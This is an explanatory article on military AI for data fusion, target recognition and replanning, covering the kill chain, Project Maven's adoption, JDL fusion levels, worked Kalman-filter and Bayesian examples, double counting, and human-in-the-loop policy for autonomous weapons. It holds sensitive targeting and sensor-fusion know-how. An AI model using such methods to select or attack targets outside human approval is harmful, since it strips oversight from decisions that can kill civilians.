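# AI for data fusion, pattern recognition and replanning in contested military environments

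## How military sensing, planning and approval fit together

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to combine reports from radars, cameras, radio receivers and people, to recognise objects and behaviour in those reports, and to change plans during an operation. The output usually goes to an officer who decides what to do, and sometimes straight to a machine that acts. Much of this happens in a contested environment, meaning one where an opponent actively disrupts sensing, navigation, communication or computing. General Dan Caine, the most senior US officer, wants his forces to assume such an environment from now on. He expects them to be "hunted by autonomous systems, jammed across the spectrum, and tracked in real time" (Harper, 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*).

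Militaries turned to this software because they were collecting more data than their analysts could examine. In 2022, the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite imagery company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its images. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites this estimate and adds that the Pentagon's own drones and satellites collect far more. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to use AI to process the backlog. The project's best-known product, the Maven Smart System, was built by the data company Palantir and is now the US military's main platform for fusing intelligence and supporting targeting. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, estimates that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing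 it. This is a rough figure from the person charged with fixing the problem, but an imbalance in that direction is plausible.

### One vehicle, from detection to decision

In a hypothetical case, a surveillance aircraft's radar detects an unidentified object moving along a minor road at night. The object is 20 kilometres from the route that a supply convoy will take in the morning.

The work starts with sensing, and every source has its own blind spots:

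- Radar sends out radio waves and times the echoes. It measures distance and speed well, in the dark and through cloud, but gives a poor idea of what the object is, and its transmissions can give away its own position.
- Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) forms images of the ground from echoes that it gathers along a flight path, by day or night and through cloud. The images look little like photographs, and moving objects come out smeared or in the wrong place.
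- Daylight cameras show the detail that people find easiest to interpret. Darkness, cloud and smoke defeat them.
- Infrared cameras record heat, so they work at night and show up a running engine, though with less detail, and thick cloud or fog still blocks them.
- Intercepted signals can show who is talking to whom and sometimes what they intend. A crew that keeps its radio off gives an interceptor nothing.
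- Human reports, from patrols or informants, carry context that no instrument records; they also arrive late, and people make mistakes or lie.
- Stored databases hold maps, earlier sightings and lists of protected sites such as hospitals. They go out of date.

Real systems draw on many more feeds than this. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected 179 data sources to its version of Maven. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown substantially.

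In the invented case, a SAR image taken ten minutes after the radar report shows a vehicle-sized object beside a barn, and a listening post has picked up a short radio transmission from roughly the same area. Data fusion combines reports from several sources into one estimate of what is where and what it is doing. The software must determine whether the three reports concern the same object. If it matches them to one object, it keeps a track, a running estimate of that object's position and motion built from successive reports.

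The next step is pattern recognition, which assigns sensor data to a category, such as a vehicle type or an unusual behaviour. Software that does this for military objects is called automatic target recognition (ATR). A drone passes over and records infrared video of a long flatbed with parallel tubes on it, and the ATR software gives a score of 0.7 to "rocket launcher" and 0.3 to "civilian lorry".

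Planning turns that estimate into candidate plans, each called a course of action (COA), such as keeping the drone overhead for another hour, sending the convoy by a longer road, or attacking the vehicle. CSIS describes public demonstrations of Maven by the Pentagon in which a user picks an object that the AI has detected and compares the aircraft or weapons within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch the result in the same interface.

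Approval must come from a person with the authority to give it. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, targeting is a commander's function, intelligence staff supply the analysis, and military lawyers advise on the law of war and the rules of engagement. The officer in the invented case has a score of 0.7, an hour-old radio intercept and a convoy that leaves at six. She reroutes the convoy and keeps the drone where it is. The convoy's new orders are the action, and assessment comes at first light, when the drone's daylight camera shows a farm lorry loaded with irrigation pipes. Rerouting delayed the convoy by forty minutes, while a strike on the same evidence would have killed the lorry's driver.

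### The kill chain and the value of speed

Soldiers use the term "kill chain" for the steps from finding a possible target to attacking it and assessing the result. The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, a military reference text, lists the six standard steps as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The aircraft's first radar contact is the "find" step. "Fix" means determining what the object is and where it is, which took the SAR image and the drone. "Target" covers both choosing a response and getting it approved, so it includes the officer's whole decision. The same sequence also applies to actions that hurt nobody, such as an airdrop.

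These six steps are part of what the U.S. Air Force calls dynamic targeting, which covers targets that are found too late to include in a plan or whose plans have changed. Deliberate targeting is used when there is time to schedule the attack. The distinction depends on how much notice there is, rather than whether the target moves, so a building can be a dynamic target if analysts found it an hour ago. The hardest cases are time-sensitive targets, which are fleeting or dangerous enough to need an immediate response.

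Minutes matter because the area to search grows quickly as a report ages. Suppose the vehicle can drive at 60 kilometres an hour in any direction. Ten minutes after the last report, it could be anywhere within 10 kilometres, an area of π × 10², or about 314 square kilometres. After two minutes, the area is π × 2², or about 13 square kilometres, which is a twenty-fifth of the size for a fifth of the delay. Roads and hills make the real areas smaller, but a report still loses value faster than its age alone would suggest.

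Commanders also want speed because the enemy is making decisions too. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, described combat as a contest between opponents who each run through a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, often called the OODA loop. In the vehicle case, sensing corresponds to observing, fusion and recognition to orienting, and planning and approval to deciding. Assessment then starts the next round of observing. The side that completes the cycle faster acts on current information while the other responds to a situation that has already passed. Boyd put most weight on orienting, which makes sense because an officer who mistook the pipes for rockets would have gained nothing by acting sooner.

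AI can also reduce the number of people needed for targeting. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023–2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the older cell, according to an assessment quoted by CSIS. However, these were exercises, and the number of targets handled per person does not measure how many of the targets were correct.

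### Rules, trained models and agents

One way for software to identify a rocket launcher is to apply a rule that a programmer has written by hand. The rule might give that label to any object that is 9 to 13 metres long, is hot at the front and carries parallel tubes. Anyone can read the rule and see why the software chose the label. But the rule fails if the crew covers the tubes with a tarpaulin, and no programmer can write a rule for every angle, shadow and season.

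A trained model replaces the rule with a very large formula whose numbers come from examples. Engineers run images that people have already labelled through the formula, measure how far its answers are from the labels, and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this many thousands of times. By December 2017, people had labelled 150,000 images for Project Maven's first training sets. The finished model works despite variation that would make the hand-written rule fail, but nobody can tell from its millions of numbers why it gave a particular answer. It is also dependable only on data that resemble its examples. A difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on is called distribution shift, and an opponent can cause it on purpose with paint, netting or a decoy.

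A large language model (LLM) is a model trained mostly on text, including books, web pages and computer code. It can answer questions in ordinary language and summarise documents, which is useful to an organisation that, according to officials, uses Maven to process some 6 million pages of text a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). An LLM agent is an LLM that plans steps, calls tools and acts on the results in a loop. If the officer asks what is near the convoy's route and what the options are, an agent might search the stored tracks, pull up the drone video, run a route planner twice and write out the COAs in one paragraph. If the search returned yesterday's track, the paragraph would contain that mistake, and she would have to retrace the agent's steps to find it.

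It is hard to tell from public sources how much LLMs add in practice. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, has said that LLMs can take in thousands of detections from image-recognition models, find patterns across time, and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions. An anonymous official at the same agency credited LLMs with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. CSIS cites both remarks from Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, and neither comes with a measurement. Developers are aiming for similar speed. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes one such tool, along with continuing concerns about how to govern software agents.

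### Decision support and autonomous weapons

The software in the vehicle case was a decision-support system, which gave information and recommendations to a person who formally made the decision. Autonomous weapons are a separate category in law and policy. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that the Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further operator input, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected.

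Academic writers more often distinguish between a human in the loop, who must approve each action, and a human on the loop, who watches and can intervene. If nobody responds, a weapon with a human in the loop waits, while one with a human on the loop goes ahead. A cut radio link is therefore far more serious with a human on the loop, because nobody can stop the weapon. The U.S. Air Force expects adversaries to remain able to deny or degrade communications.

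Whether a human is in the loop or on the loop depends on a force's orders as well as its hardware. A change of orders could move the same drone from one category to the other overnight. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drone, made by the defence company Anduril. The drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril markets it as having an operator on the loop. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target, which puts a human in the loop.

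The US Department of Defense requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase with no agreed definition. Horowitz (2025), a political scientist and former Pentagon official, points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does. The category of semi-autonomous weapons is not clearly defined either. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a commander sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one, and whether the commander's approval still covers what they find.

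Planning agents fit the definitions least well. The Pentagon's directive focuses on the weapon, but a planning agent picks out targets and drafts the attack before anyone aims one. Because a person still approves the attack, the agent formally counts as decision support, even if that person adds little. The White House ordered a review of the directive in 2026, and Just Security argues that it should say where such agents belong. Companies have a stake in the answer. Anthropic, whose model Claude supplied Maven's language functions, refused in 2026 to drop contract terms that restricted Claude's use in fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk.

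### How widely forces use these systems

Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and about 50,000 by January 2026. In September 2026, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, put the number at over 100,000 and linked the latest doubling to the war with Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

Maven now handles logistics, supply chains, force readiness and budget data as well as targeting, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), a report on remarks by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Its 100,000 users are therefore not all choosing targets. The same officer says in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) that the platform has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. The Marine Corps has moved its routine situation reports onto Maven, though only about 5,500 Marines, a small share of the service, used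 it in the month before an August 2026 training summit.

That share will probably rise. Vincent (2026) reports in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that authorised Marines at every level of command have been able to have Maven Smart System accounts since 1 October 2026, on unclassified, secret and top secret networks. The earlier licence covered only certain units on one secret network. The Coast Guard wants the system too, according to Harper (2026) in *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*. NATO allies already use it. The Pentagon's contract ceiling with Palantir for Maven is nearly $1.3 billion through 2029.

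General-purpose tools have spread much further. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform, had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*), though that figure reflects general access to AI and has little to do with targeting. Doctrine and organisation are moving in the same direction. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which relies on Bloomberg's account of internal documents, reports that in April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine that opens the way to more AI in designating targets. In early December, two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for firming up the plan (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

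## How data fusion combines sensors into one picture

In the convoy case, the software used data fusion to combine a radar contact, a SAR image and a radio intercept into the one map symbol the officer needed.

In the late 1980s, a panel of the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), a committee that oversaw American defence research, drew up a model of data fusion that engineers still use. The panel's definition of data fusion was several lines long and covered positions, identities and threats. Alan Steinberg and other developers of the model now prefer a shorter one, "the process of combining data to estimate entity states" (ISIF Perspectives on Information Fusion, 2023). An entity can be a lorry, a battalion or a radio signal. Its state is whatever the user wants to know about it, such as its position, speed or type.

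### The JDL levels

The JDL model sorts fusion problems into levels according to what the software has to estimate. On the road near the convoy, they might look like this:

- Level 0 deals with signals. The software picks out a vehicle-sized bright patch from the speckle of a radar image.
- Level 1 deals with individual objects. The software estimates that one vehicle is 10 km up the road, is heading south at 60 km/h and is probably a lorry.
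- Level 2 deals with relationships. Three vehicles keep the same spacing and stop at the same times, so they probably belong together. Steinberg, in *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment*, also places the analysis of an enemy's force structure here.
- Level 3 deals with consequences, including threats. The software predicts whether the three vehicles will reach the convoy's route before the convoy has passed.
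- Level 4 deals with the fusion system itself. One radar's reports always fall 300 metres east of everyone else's, so the software concludes that the radar is out of alignment.

Level 4 originally covered the choice of where to point the sensors next. The model's developers now treat that as a separate job, resource management, because controlling a sensor is different from estimation. The levels don't have to be carried out in numerical order. A single vehicle driving fast towards the convoy may be recognised as a threat (Level 3) before anyone knows which unit it belongs to (Level 2).

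The mathematics is most settled at Level 1. *Revisiting the JDL Data Fusion Model II* (Llinas, Bowman and colleagues, 2004) blames slow progress at Levels 2 and 3 on vague definitions. In its example, an algorithm that finds clusters of vehicles will find convoys if a convoy is just a cluster, but will report convoys that don't exist if a convoy must have a lead vehicle. The rest of this section is mostly about Level 1, since errors there carry through to every level above it.

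### Putting reports in the same terms

An aircraft's radar gives an object's distance and bearing, while a drone's camera gives its row and column in the image. Before the software can compare them, it has to convert both to positions on the same map. That requires knowing where each sensor was and which way it was pointing. An error of one degree in the radar's heading shifts the calculated position of an object 40 km away by about 700 metres. Taking more measurements with the same radar won't reduce this error, because they all share it.

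The measurements also differ in quality. Graf (2026) warns in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* that a metre, a pixel and a radian are not automatically comparable. Fusion systems usually divide each error by the normal noise of the sensor it came from, so a 50-metre miss is large for a precise sensor but trivial for a crude one.

Aligning reports in time matters just as much. A vehicle moving at 60 km/h covers 500 metres in 30 seconds, so the software has to project its older reported position forward to the time of the newer report. In the convoy case, the ten-minute gap between the radar contact and the SAR image made the match weak, unless the radar had tracked the vehicle in the meantime.

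### Deciding which report belongs to which object

Association means working out which report belongs to which object, and it is difficult even when nobody is hiding. In civil air traffic control, a radar report typically doesn't identify the aircraft and sometimes carries the wrong identity, according to an article by Henk Blom and two co-authors in ISIF Perspectives on Information Fusion. False measurements can also look like sudden turns.

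A common test, called gating, compares the gap between a report and a track with the gap that ordinary errors would produce. Suppose a track puts a lorry 10.0 km along the road with a standard deviation of 0.2 km. The standard deviation is the typical size of the error, and about two-thirds of errors are smaller. A new report puts a vehicle at 10.6 km with a standard deviation of 0.4 km. If the errors are independent, the gap has a standard deviation of √(0.2² + 0.4²), or about 0.45 km. The actual gap of 0.6 km is 1.3 times that. Errors alone would produce a gap at least that large almost one time in five, so the software accepts the match. A report at 12.0 km would be 4.5 standard deviations away, so the software would probably start a new track.

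Gating isn't enough when objects are close together. Suppose the software expects two lorries at 10.0 and 10.5 km and receives reports at 10.4 and 11.0 km. The report at 10.4 is closest to both lorries. If each lorry produced exactly one report, though, the software has to compare complete assignments:

- Giving 10.4 to the rear lorry and 11.0 to the front one produces gaps of 0.4 and 0.5, and their squares add up to 0.41.
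- Swapping the reports produces gaps of 1.0 and 0.1, and their squares add up to 1.01.

The first assignment fits better, so the report at 10.4 goes to the lorry that is further from it.

Probabilistic data association avoids a firm choice by updating each track with a weighted mixture of all the reports that could belong to it. This can pull neighbouring tracks together until they merge, so engineers developed a joint version that considers all the tracks at once. ARTAS, a tracking system run by the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, uses the joint version. It entered service in the mid-1990s and now supports controllers in 43 member states. That is good evidence that the methods work at scale, but weaker evidence that they work in contested environments, because airliners follow predictable paths and their crews want controllers to find them.

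### Combining positions

Once the software has matched two reports, it can average them, giving more weight to the more precise one. The standard method weights each report by the inverse of its variance, which is the standard deviation squared. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) derives this rule by multiplying two bell curves.

For the reports at 10.0 km (standard deviation 0.2) and 10.6 km (standard deviation 0.4), the calculation is:

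- The weights are 1/0.2² = 25 and 1/0.4² = 6.25.
- The combined position is (25 × 10.0 + 6.25 × 10.6) / 31.25 = 10.12 km.
- The combined standard deviation is √(1/31.25), or about 0.18 km.

The less precise sensor moved the combined estimate by only 120 metres, but it made that estimate slightly more precise than the better sensor's alone.

A Kalman filter repeats this calculation as the object moves, predicting where the object should be and then correcting the prediction with the next report. Suppose the lorry is at 10.0 km and driving at 1 km a minute. One minute later, the filter predicts 11.0 km. The driver may have sped up or slowed down, so the filter also increases the standard deviation, say from 0.2 to 0.3 km. A new report then puts the lorry at 11.5 km, with a standard deviation of 0.4 km.

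The filter calculates a number called the Kalman gain, which is the share of the gap that the correction should close:

gain = predicted variance / (predicted variance + report variance) = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.16) = 0.36

The new estimate is 11.0 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 11.18 km, and its standard deviation falls to 0.24 km. With a better sensor, the gain would be higher and the estimate would move further towards the report. Real filters do this calculation with matrices, so they can estimate position and speed in several directions at once.

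The basic Kalman filter assumes that motion follows a simple rule and that errors form a bell curve. A driver who turns suddenly breaks the rule. One solution, the interacting multiple model estimator, runs several Kalman filters side by side, for example one for steady motion, one for changes of speed and one for each direction of turn, and gives more weight to the one that is predicting best. The bell curve is a poor fit when the lorry could have taken either road at a fork, because it can put the best estimate in the field between them. A particle filter instead follows thousands of weighted guesses, so it can keep some on each road, but it needs more computing power.

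All these methods need someone to supply numbers, such as how often a radar detects a lorry at a given distance. Branko Ristic, also writing in ISIF Perspectives on Information Fusion, says a precise and trustworthy model of such detection rates would be almost impossible to produce. He works on filters based on possibility theory, which represents ignorance separately from chance. In one study he describes, such a filter performed the same as the standard kind when the model was right, and lost the target significantly less often when it was wrong.

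### Combining evidence about identity

The software can average the sensors' estimates of an object's position because they are numbers. To identify the object as a lorry or a rocket launcher, which are categories and can't be averaged, it can use Bayes' rule. In its simplest form, the rule multiplies the odds before the evidence arrived by how many times more likely the evidence is under one explanation than the other.

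Suppose one in 20 vehicles of this size on this road at night is a rocket launcher, so the starting odds are 1 to 19. The drone's recognition software labels the vehicle a launcher. If it gives that label to 70 percent of real launchers and 10 percent of lorries, the label is seven times as likely for a launcher, and the odds rise to 7 to 19, a probability of only about 27 percent. If a military radio transmission nearby is four times as likely when the vehicle is a launcher, the odds rise to 28 to 19, or about 60 percent.

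The result depends heavily on the starting odds. If only one vehicle in 200 were a launcher, the same evidence would give about a 12 percent chance that this vehicle is one. In wartime, the starting odds are often a guess.

### Double counting

The calculations above assume that each source makes its own errors. Suppose instead that a headquarters receives the radar report of 10.0 km and relays it under its own name as the second position report. The software now has two reports of 10.0 km, each with a standard deviation of 0.2 km. Treating them as independent gives a combined standard deviation of √(1/50), or about 0.14 km. The true standard deviation is still 0.2 km, because nobody has measured anything new. If ten copies arrive, the software will calculate 0.06 km.

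Double counting distorts identification even more. If two headquarters forward the same drone video and the software counts it twice, the odds that the object is a launcher rise from 28:19 to 196:19, and the probability rises from 60 to 91 percent, without any new evidence.

Llinas and colleagues list "rumor-propagation" as another name for this problem. Someone who hears the same story from three friends may not realise that all three heard it from one person. But sources can share errors without copying each other. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026), which deals with drones that exchange tracks, lists shared starting estimates, overlapping observations and common motion models as causes, along with relaying. For example, two drones may start from the same mistaken tip-off. Graf writes that the assumption of independent errors routinely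 fails in groups of cooperating machines.

The most precise remedy is to subtract the shared information. In the example, each report has a weight of 25, and the two have all 25 in common, so the correct total is 25 + 25 − 25 = 25, which again gives a standard deviation of 0.2. But this only works if the software can identify what the reports share. Llinas and colleagues therefore want each message to carry a "pedigree", the information about its origin that the receiver needs to process it correctly.

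Covariance intersection is a more cautious remedy for cases where nobody knows what the reports share. Instead of adding the two weights, it takes a weighted average of them:

combined weight = ω × (first weight) + (1 − ω) × (second weight)

Here ω is a number between 0 and 1, which the software chooses to minimize the final uncertainty. With the relayed copy, the combined weight is 25 for any ω, so the standard deviation correctly stays at 0.2. Engineers call this kind of method conservative. *Split Covariance Intersection with Correlated Components for Distributed Estimation* (Cros, Amblard and colleagues, 2024) explains that such a method guarantees that the user doesn't underestimate the error.

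Given the independent sensors' readings of 10.0 and 10.6 km, covariance intersection puts all the weight on the better sensor and returns 10.0 km with a standard deviation of 0.2. This caution loses the small improvement that the other sensor offered.

Covariance intersection works better when the sensors have different strengths. Suppose one sensor measures distance along the road to within 0.2 km and distance across it to within 0.8 km, while the other does the reverse. Covariance intersection gives about 0.27 km in both directions, far better than either sensor alone in its weak direction. Assuming that the sensors' errors are independent would give 0.19 km, which may be false precision. Later methods are designed to recover some of the information that covariance intersection loses. The method Cros and colleagues propose uses whatever is known about how the errors are related.

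Covariance intersection also depends on reliable inputs. If a headquarters has already double-counted a report and passes on the result with a standard deviation of 0.14, the method will use that figure without correcting it. It will not detect a false signal from an enemy either.

### Learned fusion

In the methods so far, an engineer writes the rule for combining reports. In learned fusion, a trained model works out the rule from examples. Engineers usually distinguish three designs by where the sensors' data meet:

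- Early fusion feeds the raw data from all the sensors into one model. The model can use a faint warm spot and a weak radar echo in the same place, even if neither would count as a detection alone. But the data have to line up closely, and a missing sensor can upset the whole calculation.
- Middle fusion gives each sensor its own model, which reduces the data to a set of useful features. Another model then combines the features. This keeps much of the benefit with less data to move around.
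- Late fusion lets each sensor's model reach its own conclusion and combines only the conclusions. It loses the faint clues, but it copes best with a missing sensor, and a person can see which sensor supported which answer.

Learned models are attractive mainly because nobody has to write down in advance how every combination of sensors behaves, but they need examples to train on. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, doubts that militaries have enough clean, standardised data from different kinds of sensors. Researchers were also slow to adopt deep learning. At a data fusion symposium in Bonn in October 2022, only four of the 24 presentations were about it, and most of those dealt with classification. The field has moved on since, but Blom and his co-authors argued in 2023 that self-driving cars do best with a combination of conventional filters for tracking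 and learned models for subtler patterns.

Learned fusion is harder to explain than a Kalman filter. An engineer can read the filter's gain of 0.36 and know exactly how much the last report moved the estimate, but a trained model has no single number like that. It may also go straight from raw measurements to a conclusion about the whole situation, without producing a track that anyone can check.

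The other problem is that combining sensors can magnify calibration errors. A model is well calibrated if, among all the objects it labels with 90 percent confidence, about 90 percent are labelled correctly. Suppose testers find that only 75 percent are. For one sensor this is a moderate error, but combining sensors makes it worse. If two independent sensors both report a launcher at 90 percent, and launchers and lorries are equally common, Bayes' rule gives a 98.8 percent chance that the object is a launcher. With the true figure of 75 percent, it gives 90 percent, so the chance of a mistake is 10 percent, about eight times the 1.2 percent implied by the figure the officer sees.

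### What is in service and what is being tried

Militaries have used conventional fusion for years. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Sensor fusion meets edge computing for real-time ops* (2026) cites the F-35 fighter as one of the most visible examples. The fighter's computers combine data from radar, cameras around the aircraft, and communication, navigation and identification equipment into a single picture for the pilot.

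Armies are now trying to do something similar across whole formations, with cheaper sensors. In Operation Condor, a US Army exercise in Europe, a brigade used more than 400 drones, and soldiers fused acoustic, radio, radar and infrared data where they collected it. In one scenario, acoustic sensors detected opposing forces and drones then confirmed what was there. Commanders judged the system on how quickly data led to decisions, how early it gave warning and how much it reduced their own radio emissions, according to Prus in *U.S. Army advances multi-domain sensor fusion in Europe to accelerate battlefield decision-making*. These measures are useful, but they don't show how often the fused picture was right.

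The president of General Micro Systems, which sells rugged military computers, told Military & Aerospace Electronics that effective use of AI on equipment in the field, as opposed to in data centres, is "yet to be realized".

### How an LLM agent could reconcile reports

LLM agents are at an earlier stage. Davidovic, an ethicist at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, uses Anduril's Lattice software to show where they might fit. Anduril says Lattice connects thousands of sensors and decides which data to send to whom. It can also recommend sending a drone for another look when confidence is low. Davidovic finds no public evidence that Lattice runs on an LLM agent, so her account of how an agent would fuse data is hypothetical.

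In her example, a radar measures a vehicle's speed at 45 mph, while a camera measures 38 mph. A badly designed system might show two vehicles. An LLM agent would receive a plain-language description of the situation, for example, that the force is tracking trucks off-road. It would then judge that the readings probably come from one vehicle, and that delay and viewing angle explain the difference.

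An agent could check whether the viewing angle explains the different speed readings. A camera measures how fast a vehicle moves across its picture, so a vehicle travelling at 45 mph, at 32 degrees to the plane of the picture, appears to move at 45 × cos 32°, or about 38 mph. The agent could work out the actual angle from the vehicle's track and the camera's position. If it isn't about 32 degrees, the agent could check whether the readings were taken at different times, since the driver might have sped up in between. If timing doesn't explain the difference either, the agent could ask a second drone to look from the side, and then either merge the reports or keep two tracks.

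This example is not a strong argument for using an LLM, though, because a conventional tracker can account for the viewing angle with a formula. Even without that formula, if the radar's speed has a standard deviation of 2 mph and the camera's 5 mph, the 7 mph gap is only 1.3 times their combined standard deviation, and gating would accept the match. Conventional software such as ARTAS has for decades done much better than displaying the most confident sensor's output, which is what Davidovic suggests a conventional system would probably do.

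The stronger argument for LLMs is that they can read reports that don't come as numbers, which a Kalman filter can't. In another of Davidovic's examples, a drone shows four vehicles, a patrol describes "a small convoy", and an intercepted message is a request for fuel for a different number of trucks. An LLM might point out that the mismatch is worth investigating, because some of the trucks may be elsewhere.

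Agents could also choose which sensor to use next without asking a person each time. Davidovic argues that this takes important judgments away from people, an objection that matters most in targeting. An agent could also become overconfident by double counting evidence. For example, it might keep requesting images until its confidence passes 90 percent, even though they all come from the same camera and recognition software and so share the same errors. It would be safer for the agent to gather and interpret the reports but leave the calculations to a conventional tracker that records their sources.

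The Pentagon wants to buy such agents. Its AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents in battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Days later, its Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that would let people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language. Neither the strategy nor the prize shows that an agent can fuse data reliably in combat.

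### What a fused map can hide

With or without agents, the officer ends up looking at a map. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, describes how the work changes. Machines do more of the sorting and matching before the information reaches the staff, who spend less time assembling the picture and more time testing what it means. Testing it is difficult if the display leaves out what went into it. Two identical symbols can have very different histories, as in this invented case:

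| | Vehicle A | Vehicle B |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol on the map | Lorry, moving south | Lorry, moving south |
| Original source | A radar and a drone's camera | One radar report, forwarded by two headquarters |
| Last measurement | 5 seconds ago | 12 minutes ago |
| Agreement between reports | 0.6 km apart | Identical, because they are copies |
| Possible position | Probably within a few hundred metres | Up to 12 km from the last sighting |

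The age of Vehicle B's last report is easy to miss because the Kalman filter keeps predicting the vehicle's position when no reports arrive. Vehicle B's symbol keeps moving smoothly down the road, although no sensor has detected the vehicle for 12 minutes. The filter's standard deviation grows during that time, but the officer will only know this if the display shows it.

Real sensors nearly always differ a little, so an analyst should be suspicious of the perfect agreement between Vehicle B's two reports, even though it makes Vehicle B look better confirmed than Vehicle A.

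Fusion can also hide disagreement between sensors. In the inverse-variance calculation, the combined standard deviation depends only on the sensors' precision, not on the gap between their reports. If the second sensor had put the object at 13.0 km instead of 10.6 km, the combined position would be 10.6 km, which is not near either sensor's report, and the standard deviation would still be 0.18 km. Gating should catch a gap that large, but only if the engineers have included it and set sensible limits.

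The software has most of the information it needs to warn the officer. A Kalman filter calculates the gap between each report and the filter's prediction, and how large that gap should normally be. Pfaff argues that AI-enabled command systems should make uncertainty visible, and warns against staff treating a probability as a certainty. A display could fade old tracks, draw a circle around each possible position and list the original sources when the officer selects a symbol.

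The sources are the hardest part to keep because they have to be sent with the track. Fusing data where soldiers collect it, as in Operation Condor, saves radio capacity that may be scarce in a contested environment. But a headquarters that receives only the finished track can't tell which data went into it. A short pedigree, listing the sensor, the time of the measurement and any earlier tracks used in the estimate, would take up far less capacity than the raw video. It would be enough to expose both the copied report and the 12-minute delay in the case of Vehicle B.

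## How machines recognise objects and patterns of behaviour

Both vehicles on the officer's map carried the label "lorry". Recognition software supplies such labels, and one short word can cover several different judgments. People often run four tasks together:

- Detection means finding that something is there. The software marks a vehicle-sized object and ignores the barn next to it.
- Classification means assigning the object to a category, such as lorry, tank or rocket launcher.
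- Identification means establishing which individual object or person it is, for example the same lorry that left a depot yesterday.
- Inference about intent or status means judging what people are doing and why, and whether they are fighters, farmers or an ambulance crew.

The evidence gets harder to find further down the list. Detection needs only a contrast with the background, and classification needs a recognisable shape. Identification needs something that other lorries of the same model lack, such as a number plate, a dent or an unbroken track from an earlier sighting. Intent never appears in the image, because it isn't a property of the lorry. The score of 0.7 for "rocket launcher" in the convoy case was a classification score, so it gave the officer no information about who was driving or why.

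Errors also accumulate. If the software gets each of the first three tasks right 90 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all three right about 73 percent of the time (0.9³).

*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the standard design for recognising targets in radar images to a 1993 system from Lincoln Laboratory, an American defence research centre. Its first stage searched a large radar image quickly for candidate spots, its second rejected natural clutter such as trees, and its third classified what was left. A common method for the first stage compares each spot with the brightness around it. If the software flags anything five times as bright as its surroundings, the threshold in a field with an average brightness of 10 is 50, and a lorry with a brightness of 100 stands out. In a town with an average of 40, the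 threshold rises to 200 and the software misses the same lorry. This rule keeps the number of false alarms steady but misses more vehicles in built-up areas.

### Training and scoring a detector

To train a detector, people first draw boxes around the objects in thousands of images and label each box. Training then reduces the model's error step by step. A loss function measures that error, as Vasankari explains in the dissertation *War Machine Learning* (2026). For classification, a common loss is the negative logarithm of the score the model gave the correct label. If the image shows a lorry and the model gave "lorry" a score of 0.3, the loss is −ln 0.3, or about 1.2. At a score of 0.9, it would be about 0.1. A detector has a second loss for the gap between its box and the one a person drew.

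Engineers keep some labelled images out of training and use them as a test. Suppose the test contains 100 rocket launchers and 1,000 other vehicles, and the detector flags 90 vehicles, of which 80 are launchers. The usual measures are:

- Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 80/90, or 89 percent.
- Recall is the share of launchers that the detector found, here 80/100, or 80 percent.
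- The false-alarm rate is the share of other vehicles that it wrongly flagged, here 10/1,000, or 1 percent.
- The F1 score combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.84.

The detector gives each object a score and flags those above a threshold that someone has to choose. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. A force that uses flags to decide where to send a drone for a second look can accept a low threshold, since a false alarm wastes only some flying time, but the same threshold would be reckless if the next step were a strike.

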